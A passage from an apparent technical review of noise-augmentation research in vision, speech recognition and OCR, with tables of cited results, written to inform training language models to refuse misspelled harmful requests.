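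Language models seem to do something similar with typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* describes a test in which models name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". Some units inside the models respond more strongly to definitions with typos than to clean ones, even when the clean text is split into the same number of tokens. Switching off the 0.5% of units with the largest difference reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86% to 73%. Switching off random units made no real difference. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the units that help with typos also help with ordinary reading.

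A model that compensates for each kind of noise may have no correction for an unfamiliar kind. It also retains information about how a request was spelled, and refusal training could teach it to refuse because of the spelling.

The least useful thing a model can do with noisy training data is memorize how the noise was generated. If a program always replaces a letter with the one to its right on the keyboard, a model could learn to read "p" as "o" without getting better at handling any other typo. Engineers have seen speech recognizers memorize recorded noise. In image recognition, *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies the strength of the noise at random because models memorize noise of a fixed strength and then generalize poorly.

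### How far tolerance reaches

Early results from image recognition were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories, each on a different distortion. Each network did better than people on the distortion it was trained on, but the training rarely improved its performance on other distortions and sometimes worsened it. Salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) and uniform noise (which shifts every pixel by a random amount) look much alike to people, but a network trained on the first performed close to chance on the second.

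Training on more distortions did not make the networks reliable on noise they had not seen. The researchers trained two further networks on eight image conditions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. The networks were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

Rusak and colleagues got a better result with milder noise. They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise. They then tested it on ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with 15 artificial corruptions. Accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions, which were not in the training data, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. They point out that Geirhos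 and colleagues had used much stronger noise. Starting from a trained network may also have helped.

Increasing tolerance to one kind of noise did not keep improving tolerance to others. Rusak and colleagues also trained the network against a second network that searched for the most damaging pixel noise. The typical amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose from 74.8 to 136.7, in their measure of distance between images, but accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%.

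In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) propose that noise training helps with a new corruption to the extent that some training images resemble it. They measured resemblance by comparing how each transformation changes a trained network's activations, and took the distance from a test corruption to the closest training transformation. Across 512 combinations of image transformations, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

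They then built a second test from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network with standard training. The last column below is calculated from their error rates.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) | Share of improvement that carried over (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
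| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |

Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of an image, while the other methods use a broader range of transformations. Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage over standard training on the ten dissimilar corruptions. Almost all of the remaining advantage came from two of those corruptions. Without them, its error was 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training.

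These results favour variety in training noise. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. A developer may therefore be able to include many noise families with only a few examples of each.

Light noise seems to matter too. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares augmentation methods on corrupted images, deliberate attacks and changes of visual style. Every method that sometimes left images almost unchanged improved overall robustness. The equivalent for spelling would be to include requests with no typos or just one alongside heavily misspelled ones.

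Data augmentation remains a dominant approach to corrupted images, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), but it has become harder to tell what models have learned from it. Large image models train on pictures from the web, which already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones, so a good score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, may reflect familiarity with such corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. One large model recognized 99.8% of clean images but an average of only 57% of the distorted ones. Training on those exact distortions raised the average to 88%, and accuracy on clean images was 99.2%.

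Li and colleagues also found that the best of the 58 models they tested matched or beat the best human participants on most of the distortions, which those models had probably never seen. Broad training on ordinary data can therefore make a model tolerate new noise without augmentation aimed at it.

For text, Tao and colleagues report that training on noise improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% without lowering performance on clean input. They tie this robustness to the scale of disturbance used in training, which suggests that resemblance between misspellings depends partly on how they change the tokens. However, removing an important word altered a model's representation of a sentence more than respelling one did, even when the same number of tokens changed.

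Unlike the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch, language models have already seen many misspellings in pretraining. They mainly lack examples of refusing misspelled requests. Noisy refusal training may therefore only need to connect refusal to words the model can already read, and that connection might hold for any readable misspelling. The benefit would be narrower if it depends on how closely the training noise resembles the test noise, as in Mintun and colleagues' experiments. Training on adjacent-key typos would then help with other letter substitutions, which break words into similar fragments, but much less with letters spaced apart or replaced by digits.

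## What did speech recognition learn from adding noise to its training data?

Speech recognizers trained on artificially noisy recordings make far fewer errors in noise, including kinds of noise absent from their training. Varying the training noise extends the improvement to more kinds of noise. These recognizers usually make a few more errors on clean speech, however. Training on varied real recordings, with no background noise mixed in, also made Whisper one of the most robust recognizers.

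### How engineers make speech noisy

In the 1980s, researchers trained recognizers on speech in several speaking styles, such as fast and loud, and called this multi-style training. The name later came to include training on speech mixed with background noise. Researchers add noise to clean recordings mainly because it is cheaper than collecting transcribed speech in noisy places. *Deep Speech* (2014), which describes an early recognizer built around a single neural network, calls collecting such speech impractical.

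Engineers choose how loud the noise should be by setting a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, reach the chosen ratio by multiplying the noise by a factor α before adding it:

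noisy recording = speech + α × noise

α = √(10^(−SNR/10) × speech power / noise power)

If the two recordings start with equal power, a target of 10 dB gives an α of about 0.32, and a target of −10 dB gives about 3.2. The same SNR can still mean different amounts of noise in different papers. Kolbæk (2018) points out in *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* that silence at the start and end of a recording lowers the measured power of the speech, so a program that includes the silence adds less noise. The difference can exceed 1 dB.

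Adding echo requires a different method. A program first works out what a microphone in a given room would pick up from one sharp click, including the click and the fainter reflections that follow. It then replaces every instant of the speech with a scaled copy of that pattern and adds the copies together.

SpecAugment, a popular alternative to adding noise, hides random blocks of time or frequency in the spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time. The recognizer learns to identify the words from what is left.

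### Seen and unseen noise

Some experiments train the recognizer on noisy speech. Others train a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise from a recording before it reaches a listener or a recognizer. Both networks learn from speech artificially mixed with noise, so both kinds of experiment can show how far training on one type of noise carries over to another.

Kolbæk trained denoisers on different combinations of seven noises, all mixed at −5 dB with one woman's speech. Speech-shaped noise is a steady hiss with the frequency profile of speech, babble is six streams of speech at once, and the sound effects range from animals to explosions. The table shows the change in estimated intelligibility, which has a maximum score of 1.

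| Noise in the test | Score without denoiser | Trained on speech-shaped noise | Trained on babble | Trained on both | Both plus street | All seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech-shaped | 0.519 | +0.220 | +0.083 | +0.207 | +0.209 | +0.203 |
| Babble | 0.482 | +0.029 | +0.217 | +0.210 | +0.211 | +0.199 |
| Street | 0.590 | +0.122 | −0.079 | +0.080 | +0.174 | +0.171 |
| Pedestrian area | 0.504 | +0.095 | −0.008 | +0.078 | +0.139 | +0.158 |
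| Café | 0.572 | +0.072 | −0.007 | +0.065 | +0.143 | +0.165 |
| Bus | 0.703 | +0.071 | −0.058 | +0.003 | +0.112 | +0.128 |
| Sound effects | 0.685 | +0.015 | +0.028 | +0.038 | +0.072 | +0.119 |

The denoiser trained only on babble worked well on babble, but it made speech in street, pedestrian, café and bus noise less intelligible than it was without a denoiser. Training on a narrow range of noise can therefore do harm on other kinds of noise. Adding a second noise type to the training data did not always help. The denoiser trained on both speech-shaped noise and babble did worse on street noise than the one trained on speech-shaped noise alone.

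Adding street noise to the training data more than doubled the improvement on café noise and raised the improvement on bus noise from 0.003 to 0.112, although the training data included neither. The street, pedestrian, café and bus recordings come from one collection and are fairly similar, so this result fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that image training helps most with corruptions that resemble the training data. The sound effects are a harder test because they are so unlike the other noises. A denoiser trained on the other six noises raised the score on sound effects by 0.093, which is 78% of the gain from including them in training.

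The denoiser trained on all seven noises did nearly as well as the specialists on speech-shaped noise and babble, losing only about 8% of their improvement. Training on a wide range of noise levels also worked nearly as well as training on one. With speech-shaped noise, a denoiser trained only at −5 dB improved intelligibility by 0.219 at that level, while one trained on levels from −15 to 20 dB improved it by 0.210. The denoiser trained on the wider range did far better at −15 dB (0.072 against 0.016), and at 20 dB it slightly improved intelligibility while the other slightly reduced it.

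Training data needs varied speech as well as varied noise. A denoiser trained on one woman's voice in babble raised the score for her speech by 0.131 and for other women's by 0.046, but lowered it for men's by 0.093. With 20 women and 20 men in the training data, the score for new speakers rose by 0.111. If refusal training behaves similarly, adding typos to requests on a few topics may not help much with misspelled requests on others.

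### How many noises are enough?

Serdyuk, Audhkhasi and colleagues (2016), in *Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested the effect of adding noise to a recognizer's training data. They used Aurora-4, a benchmark of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* with six kinds of noise added. They began by training on clean speech plus airport noise, then added babble, car, restaurant, street and train noise one at a time. They ran every version on the same tests, which covered all six noises, and measured word error rates in per cent.

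| Noise types in training | Average of all tests | Clean speech | Noisy speech, same microphone | Average with invariance training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.14 | 7.57 | 14.09 | 16.36 |
| 2 | 17.39 | 6.58 | 13.28 | 15.56 |
| 3 | 14.67 | 5.08 | 12.44 | 14.24 |
| 4 | 13.84 | 5.29 | 9.97 | 13.61 |
| 5 | 13.02 | 5.34 | 9.42 | 13.41 |
| 6 | 12.60 | 4.61 | 8.86 | 12.62 |

Training on six noise types instead of one cut the average error by 31%. However, these averages include both seen and unseen noise, and each type added to training left one fewer unseen noise in the test.

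Each noise type also added 446 recordings to the training data. The researchers repeated the noisy recordings until they made up half of every training batch, so with only airport noise, the recognizer trained on each noisy recording about ten times as often as each clean one. Errors on clean speech fell by 39% as noise types were added, which suggests that part of the benefit came from having more recordings and less repetition.

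The last column shows results from a different training method. Serdyuk and colleagues gave the recognizer an extra branch trained to distinguish noisy speech from clean speech, and adjusted the rest of the network to make that branch fail. This pushes the recognizer to ignore noise instead of compensating for it. The method lowered the average error by 1.8 points with one or two noise types and made no difference with six, so it helped mainly when the training noise was limited.

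Keren, Han and Schuller (2018) ran a cleaner test of variety in *Scaling Speech Enhancement in Unseen Environments with Noise Embeddings*. They trained identical denoisers on the same 360 hours of speech, changing only the number of background recordings mixed into it. A recognizer that they did not retrain then transcribed the denoised speech. All the backgrounds in the test were new to the denoisers.

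| Input to the recognizer | Word error rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Clean speech | 4.21 |
| Noisy speech, no denoiser | 34.04 |
| Denoiser trained on 200 backgrounds | 21.51 |
| Denoiser trained on 1,000 backgrounds | 20.54 |
| Denoiser trained on 16,784 backgrounds | 16.78 |

Training with 200 backgrounds closed 42% of the gap between noisy and clean speech, and training with all 16,784 closed 58%. The first 200 therefore produced most of the improvement. The error rate kept falling as more were added, by about 0.4 points per doubling from 200 to 1,000 backgrounds and about 0.9 points per doubling after that. With all the backgrounds, it was still four times the rate for clean speech. The training and test backgrounds came from the same collection of YouTube clips, so backgrounds from elsewhere might have been harder.

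Training noise can be useful even if it doesn't sound realistic. In *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models* (2021), Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues trained a recognizer for the Aurora-4 benchmark without any recorded noise. Their program filtered out parts of the frequency range, added random hiss, and simulated echo, so every background noise in the test was new to the recognizer. The average word error rate was 26.98% after training on clean speech alone, 10.26% with the program's noise, and 7.80% with the noises and microphones used in the test. The program's noise therefore gave 87% of the improvement that training on the test's own noises and microphones gave.

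The individual corruptions had different effects. When Oglic and colleagues removed one that added hiss at low frequencies, errors on speech with background babble rose from 6.58% to 9.86%, but errors on noisy speech from unfamiliar microphones fell slightly. Removing a corruption that replaced the highest and lowest frequencies with hiss raised errors on clean speech from unfamiliar microphones from 7.79% to 12.29%. Removing plain hiss across all frequencies improved this mixture, lowering the average error from 10.55% to 10.26%. A developer choosing typo families for refusal training could run the same kind of test, removing one family at a time to see which failures return.

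### Memorizing the noise

A recognizer can also learn the particular recordings used as noise. *Deep Speech* gives the example of making 1,000 hours of noisy speech from 10 hours of noise. Each stretch of noise would then occur about a hundred times, and the network might memorize it and subtract it from the mixture. That would lower the training error without improving recognition in real settings. The paper proposes using roughly as much unique noise as speech.

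Memorized noise can also inflate test results. Kolbæk lists several denoising studies that trained and tested on exactly the same stretches of noise, which makes a system look much better than it would on a new recording of the same kind of noise. His own experiments used separate stretches of each noise for training and testing. "Seen noise" can therefore mean either a familiar kind of noise or a familiar recording, and good results on a familiar recording are much weaker evidence that a system works.

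Fixed training sets carry the same risk. Oglic and colleagues note that engineers often add noise to the recordings once, before training starts, so the network is trained on identical noise in every pass. They added new random hiss to each simulated echo partly to prevent this. Varying the noise is very easy with text, since a program can generate new typos each time an example is used.

However, adding too much noise makes training harder and can worsen results, while adding too little leaves the recognizer weak in loud noise, according to *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on a later version of the system. Its developers combined several thousand hours of randomly chosen clips into hundreds of hours of noise.

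### From simulated noise to real rooms

In the experiments above, researchers added noise by computer to both the training and test recordings. Such mixtures miss some features of real recordings. People raise their voices in noisy rooms, for example, and Pranida and colleagues mention overlapping conversations and different recording devices. The added noise can also be unrealistic. *Deep Speech* found that mixing many clips from online videos could produce sounds unlike those in real places, and rejected clips whose average power at different frequencies was far from that of real noisy recordings.

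Oglic and colleagues ran one test on real recordings, using AMI, a collection of meetings recorded both through headsets and through a distant microphone. They trained a recognizer on the headset recordings, with and without their artificial corruptions, and tested it on the distant ones. The corruptions reduced its word error rate from 85.0% to 59.3%. That is close to the 57.0% reached by an earlier recognizer that other researchers had adapted with real distant recordings, although the two recognizers had different designs.

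This is good evidence that training on artificial noise can help a recognizer handle real noise. But the improved recognizer still made about six errors for every ten words spoken.

Collecting more speech did not remove the weakness either. In *Deep Speech 2*, adding more transcribed recordings to the training data reduced errors on both ordinary and noisy speech, but the relative gap between the two stayed at around 60%.

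### Varied real recordings

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues relied instead on the variety of speakers, devices and places in Whisper's internet recordings to make the model robust. They compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, but their error rates differed widely on other recordings.

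| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 (%) | Whisper Large V2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Common Voice (volunteers' own recordings) | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| CallHome (telephone calls) | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| AMI, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |

Across all the tests other than clean LibriSpeech, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average.

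The version in this comparison, Large V2, did use some augmentation. The original Whisper models used none, but the developers trained Large V2 for two and a half times as many passes and added SpecAugment and two other methods that discourage memorization. SpecAugment could therefore explain part of the 55.2%. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the smallest Whisper model, which had no augmentation, made far more errors on LibriSpeech than the best LibriSpeech-trained model but roughly matched it on the other test sets.

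Radford and colleagues also added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and tested Whisper against 14 other models. Many of the others did better in very light noise, as expected of models trained mainly on LibriSpeech. Once crowded-pub noise came within 10 dB of the speech, Whisper did best. Whisper's training recordings varied in accent, vocabulary and subject as well as noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

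A broader test gives a similar ranking. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) tested recognizers on 114 kinds of disturbance, from background noise and echo to changes of pitch. It measured how much the word error rate rose above its level on clean speech, giving less weight to rises on severely degraded audio. Whisper large-v2 had the smallest average rise in English. Canary, an Nvidia recognizer that led a popular public ranking at the time, came fifth.

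| | Whisper large-v2 | Canary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word error rate on clean speech (%) | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Weighted rise with white noise | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Weighted rise with everyday background noise | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Weighted rise with echo and room acoustics | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Weighted rise with special effects | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| Average weighted rise, all groups | 13.0 | 17.5 |

The two models performed almost equally well with white noise and fairly similarly with background noise. Most of the difference came from echo and special effects, which a test limited to noise would have missed. Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's training data included films, music and speech recorded in many kinds of rooms.

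The amount of training data seems to matter less than what it contains. In the benchmark, larger models tended to be more robust, while the number of hours of training data made little difference. Some wav2vec and HuBERT models were pretrained on 60,000 hours of speech and still did badly with accents, echo and speech recorded at social gatherings. The ranking of models also changes when someone designs the noise to fool a particular recognizer.

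Pranida and colleagues tested whether added noise still helps a model already as robust as Whisper. They trained it further on about 60 hours each of Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages it handled badly, with and without added background sounds such as traffic and sirens. They then tested it with eight kinds of sound not used in training, including squeaks and pink noise (a hiss strongest at low frequencies). The table gives word error rates in per cent for the Large-v3 model.

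| Language and training | −20 dB | −10 dB | 0 dB | 10 dB | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sundanese, clean speech | 107.27 | 79.05 | 12.80 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Sundanese, added noise | 65.07 | 32.23 | 9.30 | 5.07 | 4.10 |
| Javanese, clean speech | 119.07 | 98.30 | 41.02 | 25.48 | 21.14 |
| Javanese, added noise | 219.07 | 68.47 | 35.18 | 25.16 | 22.50 |

Training with noise more than halved the errors in Sundanese at −10 dB and also reduced them in Javanese. At −20 dB, where the noise has a hundred times the power of the speech, the Javanese error rate nearly doubled. A rate above 100% means the recognizer is adding words that weren't spoken, so noise training seems to have replaced one kind of failure with another here. Averaged over all levels below 0 dB, the Javanese error rate rose from 100.76% to 114.95%, which hides the improvement at −10 dB.

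SpecAugment helped less than added noise in Sundanese. Below 0 dB, it reduced the average error from 79.91% to 67.59%, while added noise reduced it to 41.37%. In Javanese, it did better than added noise at the same levels, with an average error of 88.48%. But when Oglic and colleagues tried it on a simpler network, the average error on Aurora-4 rose from 19.12% to between 19.69% and 21.39%, depending on how they applied it. They suspect that SpecAugment suits recurrent networks, which process speech step by step, better than simple ones.

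### The price on clean speech

In most of these experiments, training with noise made recognition of clean speech slightly worse. The table adds several results to those for Large-v3 above.

| Training method | Clean test speech | Error without it (%) | Error with it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented noise (Oglic and colleagues) | Aurora-4 | 1.96 | 2.54 |
| Noise matched to the test (Oglic and colleagues) | Aurora-4 | 1.96 | 2.32 |
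| Invented noise, simpler network (Oglic and colleagues) | Aurora-4 | 3.27 | 3.92 |
| SpecAugment, simpler network (Oglic and colleagues) | Aurora-4 | 3.27 | 3.72 to 4.04 |
| Invented noise and echo (Oglic and colleagues) | AMI headsets | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Recorded noise, Whisper Medium (Pranida and colleagues) | Sundanese | 4.03 | 5.46 |
| Recorded noise, Whisper Tiny (Pranida and colleagues) | Javanese | 60.42 | 65.09 |

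All eight Whisper models that Pranida and colleagues trained with noise got worse on clean speech, by between 0.4 and 4.7 points. SpecAugment barely affected the same models, with changes between −0.2 and +0.6 points. By contrast, Serdyuk and colleagues found that errors on clean speech fell as they added noise types, but they did not train a version without noise.

Training with noise lowers overall error only if enough of the speech the system receives is noisy. In Oglic and colleagues' first experiment, invented noise added 0.58 points of error on clean speech and removed 12.61 points on noisy speech from the same microphone, so overall error falls if more than about 4% of the speech is noisy. For Whisper Large-v3 in Sundanese, training with noise added 0.38 points on clean speech but removed only 0.72 points, on average, at noise levels from 0 to 20 dB. If all the noise were that mild,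 more than a third of recordings would have to be noisy for overall error to fall.

Refusal is a choice between a few responses, so it may be closer to recognizing spoken commands than to transcribing speech. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, found that training command classifiers with noise made them more robust in some configurations. They measured both the overall gain in accuracy and the gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Both measures are necessary because the gap can also narrow when accuracy on familiar data falls.

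### Removing noise before recognition

Instead of retraining a recognizer, engineers can put a denoiser in front of it. Whether this helps depends on the denoiser. In Keren and colleagues' experiment, a traditional statistical method called Log-MMSE raised the average error from 34.04% to 35.38%. It also raised the error at 25 dB, where there was hardly any noise to remove, from 5.19% to 6.21%. A neural denoiser trained on 16,784 noise backgrounds lowered the error at that level to 4.64%.

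Giving the denoiser a short recording of the background alone, made just before the person spoke, lowered the average error from 16.78% to 15.46%. At 25 dB the error was 4.05%, slightly less than the 4.21% for the original clean recordings, possibly because the denoiser also removed faint noise that was already in them.

Good scores on automatic measures do not guarantee that people will understand denoised speech. When Kolbæk played denoised speech to ten Danish students, denoising had made the speech easier to understand for some combinations of noise type and loudness and harder for others.

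A denoiser may be less useful to a modern recognizer. The recognizer Keren and colleagues used made about one error for every three words in noise, so it had a lot of room to improve. Whisper makes fewer errors without a denoiser. Gong and colleagues also found that Whisper seems to identify background noise and adjust for it, which suggests that removing or distorting the noise could even increase its errors.

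The counterpart for text would be a spelling corrector that runs before the language model. It would let the model apply its existing refusal training to familiar words, but a wrong correction could change the meaning of a request.

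## What did OCR learn from artificially damaged and synthetic text?

OCR systems trained on artificial images can read ordinary printed pages almost as well as systems trained on real ones, but they make more severe errors on difficult pages. Variety in the training images has mattered more than realistic backgrounds, and adding a small number of real images closes much of the remaining gap. The errors that OCR leaves in text are the closest parallel to misspelled requests. Training on imitations of an OCR program's errors works better than training on random errors, but the benefit can disappear when the text comes from a different kind of program.

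### Damaging clean pages

Around 1990, Henry Baird of Bell Labs proposed a model of document defects that treats printing and scanning as a series of physical steps, each with a few adjustable numbers. Skew rotates the page. Blur spreads each dot of ink over its neighbours. The threshold sets how dark a point must be to count as black. A high threshold erases thin strokes, so an "e" can look like a "c". A low one thickens strokes, so "r" and "n" can merge and look like an "m". A program can choose these numbers at random to make thousands of damaged copies of one page without changing the correct text.

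Today's software imitates many more kinds of damage. *Augraphy* (Groleau, Chee and colleagues, 2022) describes a free library with 26 kinds, grouped by when they happen to a document. Some affect the ink, such as streaks from an empty cartridge. Some affect the paper, and others happen after printing, such as folds and marks from a dirty photocopier. When the researchers used the library to damage 15 clean documents, the widely used OCR program Tesseract became 52% less accurate on average, although people could still read the text.

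Damage is only useful for training if the original answer is still correct. *WeVisDoc* (2026) rejects damaged pages on which some text has become unreadable, or keeps only the part that is still visible. *MinerU-Diffusion* (2026) leaves out bending and rotation when the task is to locate the parts of a page, because moving the text changes the right answer. Similarly, in refusal training, if a harmful request is corrupted until nobody can tell what it meant, training the model to refuse it might teach the model to refuse gibberish.

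### Drawing pages from text

A program can also create training images from only text and fonts. Because it starts from the text, every image comes with a correct transcript. *Persian Pixel* (Mahdi and Malik, 2026) used seven fonts and more than 25 kinds of damage to make over 343,000 images of Persian text. Persian letters join up and can take up to four shapes depending on their position in a word, so pasting separate letters side by side would not produce normal Persian writing. Several letters also differ only in their dots, which blur can easily erase.

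Guan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PreP-OCR*, combined drawn text with artificial damage in a system for reading old books:

1. A program draws lines of text in various fonts, with uneven spacing and slight tilts and bends.
2. It damages each image with noise, blur, lower resolution, scratches, stains and paper textures, in random order. It also joins pieces with different fonts and amounts of damage, because real pages wear unevenly.
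3. A restoration network learns from 90,000 of these image pairs to turn the damaged version back into the clean one.
4. The trained network restores a real scanned page, and an OCR program reads the result.
5. A second model, trained on text with artificial OCR errors, corrects the transcript.

The researchers tested the system on 13,831 pages from 40 real books printed between the 15th and 19th centuries. The table gives character error rates in per cent, with Tesseract as the OCR program.

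| Language | Original scans | After restoration | After restoration and correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5.91 | 2.81 | 2.00 |
| French | 5.16 | 2.89 | 1.53 |
| Spanish | 7.12 | 3.42 | 2.57 |

The restoration network had trained only on artificially damaged English text, yet it roughly halved the errors on real pages in all three languages. This is strong evidence that training on artificial noise can prepare a system for real noise.

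But artificial damage can be a misleading test. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes simulated scans that matched real ones in resolution and compression and carried the same "TESTING COPY" stamp. A model that reads page images directly had a joint score for answers and evidence of 0.825 on undamaged documents and 0.756 on the simulated scans. On the real scans, it got only 17.6% of the answers right. The real scans were of different documents, so damage may not explain the whole drop, but a developer who had tested only on the simulation would have expected a far better result.

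### Real and synthetic training images

The longest record of comparisons comes from scene text recognition, the reading of words in photographs, such as those on shop signs. For years, researchers trained these systems on two synthetic collections totalling 16 million word images, because they thought there were too few labelled photographs. In *What If We Only Use Real Datasets for Scene Text Recognition?*, Baek, Matsui and Aizawa (2021) gathered 276,000 real word images from 11 public datasets and tested that belief on CRNN, a small, fast recognizer, and TRBA, a larger, more accurate one. The table shows the percentage of words each recognizer read correctly.

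| Training images | CRNN | TRBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million synthetic | 75.8 | 85.7 |
| 277,000 synthetic | 65.1 | 75.9 |
| 276,000 real | 74.8 | 86.6 |
| 16 million synthetic, then 276,000 real | 82.1 | 90.0 |

The real images did about as well as 58 times as many synthetic ones. With equal numbers, real images were about 10 points better.

The standard tests also greatly understated the weakness of synthetic training. In *Revisiting Scene Text Recognition*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Union14M, a new collection that included 4 million labelled real images, to test 13 recognizers trained on synthetic images. The recognizers averaged 87.0% accuracy on the six usual benchmarks but 66.5% on the new images. Retraining them on real images added 3.9 points on the usual benchmarks and 19.6 points on a harder benchmark built from the new collection.

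Many of the failures involved kinds of text that were rare in the synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues counted vertical words in only about 7,000 of the 17 million synthetic images, compared with 110,000 of the 4 million real ones. MATRN, one of the best recognizers, read 13.4% of tilted, vertical or reversed words correctly after training on synthetic images and 64.7% after training on real ones. The synthetic images also contained mostly ordinary words, and the recognizers became biased toward them. They could read "YQJ" as "you", or complete a cropped "ight" as "might" or "light".

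Better synthetic data has since narrowed the gap. In *What's Wrong with Synthetic Data for Scene Text Recognition?*, Ye, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that adds curved and tilted text, random strings, whole phrases and many more fonts. They trained the same recognizer on different sets of images and measured the percentage of words it read correctly. The harder benchmark is from Jiang and colleagues, and its general photographs are a broad sample of the whole collection.

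| Training images | Usual benchmarks | Harder benchmark, average | General photographs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.9 million older synthetic | 93.9 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| 5 million varied synthetic | 95.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| 3.2 million real | 96.6 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 5 million varied synthetic and 32,000 real | 96.4 | 87.3 | 82.3 |

On average, the new synthetic images closed 80% of the gap between the older synthetic images and real ones. But six of the seven groups in that average are specific difficulties, such as curved text, that the program's designers had set out to imitate. On general photographs, the new images closed only 49% of the gap. A developer who designs training noise around a benchmark's categories can therefore get an average that overstates the improvement on ordinary input.

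Pipatanakul (2026) found in *How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?* that averages can hide another weakness when training a small general model to read whole pages of Thai. One synthetic set put Thai text into English page layouts. The other erased the text on real Thai pages and redrew it with fonts. The table gives character error rates in per cent. The median describes a typical page, while the overall rate counts every character and so reflects the worst pages too.

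| Training pages | Print, median page | Print, overall | Handwriting, median page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 14.47 | 28.62 | 61.59 |
| Synthetic, from English pages | 5.07 | 16.90 | 43.99 |
| Synthetic, from Thai pages | 1.82 | 16.20 | 36.27 |
| Real print | 1.31 | 9.79 | 36.14 |
| Real print and handwriting | 1.40 | 8.49 | 26.05 |

Training on redrawn Thai pages gave 96% of the improvement that training on real print gave when measured on the median page, but only 66% when measured by the overall rate. Synthetic training therefore left more of the severe failures. The comparison may slightly favour real pages, because their training labels and the test answers both began as output from the same commercial OCR system. The pattern is still a warning for safety training, where a few severe failures can matter more than performance on a typical request.

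The gap also depends on the task. *DocDjinn* (2026) reports that real training data beat synthetic data by about 5 points on a test of questions about documents, but by 37 to 45 points on CORD, a collection of receipts.

Large general models can now do better than small specialized ones trained either way. In Pipatanakul's tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash made no errors on the median printed page and had an overall error rate of 3.56%. An earlier Gemini model had helped prepare the test answers, which may have improved its score. The result still resembles Whisper's in speech recognition, where broad training data made a model robust without noise designed for the task.

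### New handwriting styles

Handwriting is harder to imitate than print because people write so differently. In *Advancing Offline Handwritten Text Recognition*, a review of methods for creating handwriting data, Rassul, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) conclude that simple distortions such as rotating, stretching and bending require few resources and are still useful, but often do not capture the variety of real handwriting. A stretched sample still has the letter shapes of the person who wrote it.

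Generative models can produce samples in new styles. Over 60% of the studies in the review used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. These networks need much more computing power and sometimes produce the same few styles repeatedly. They also inherit the gaps in their training data, which often covers few languages and styles.

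In Pipatanakul's experiment, a model trained on synthetic pages with few handwriting fonts had a median error rate of 38.9% on the more legible handwritten pages. Adding pages in more handwriting fonts lowered it to 34.8%, and replacing the letters on those pages with samples of real handwriting lowered it to 30.7%. Training on whole pages of real print and handwriting gave 20.8%. Real letters closed part of the gap with real pages, but a program that chooses each letter separately cannot reproduce how one person writes a whole page.

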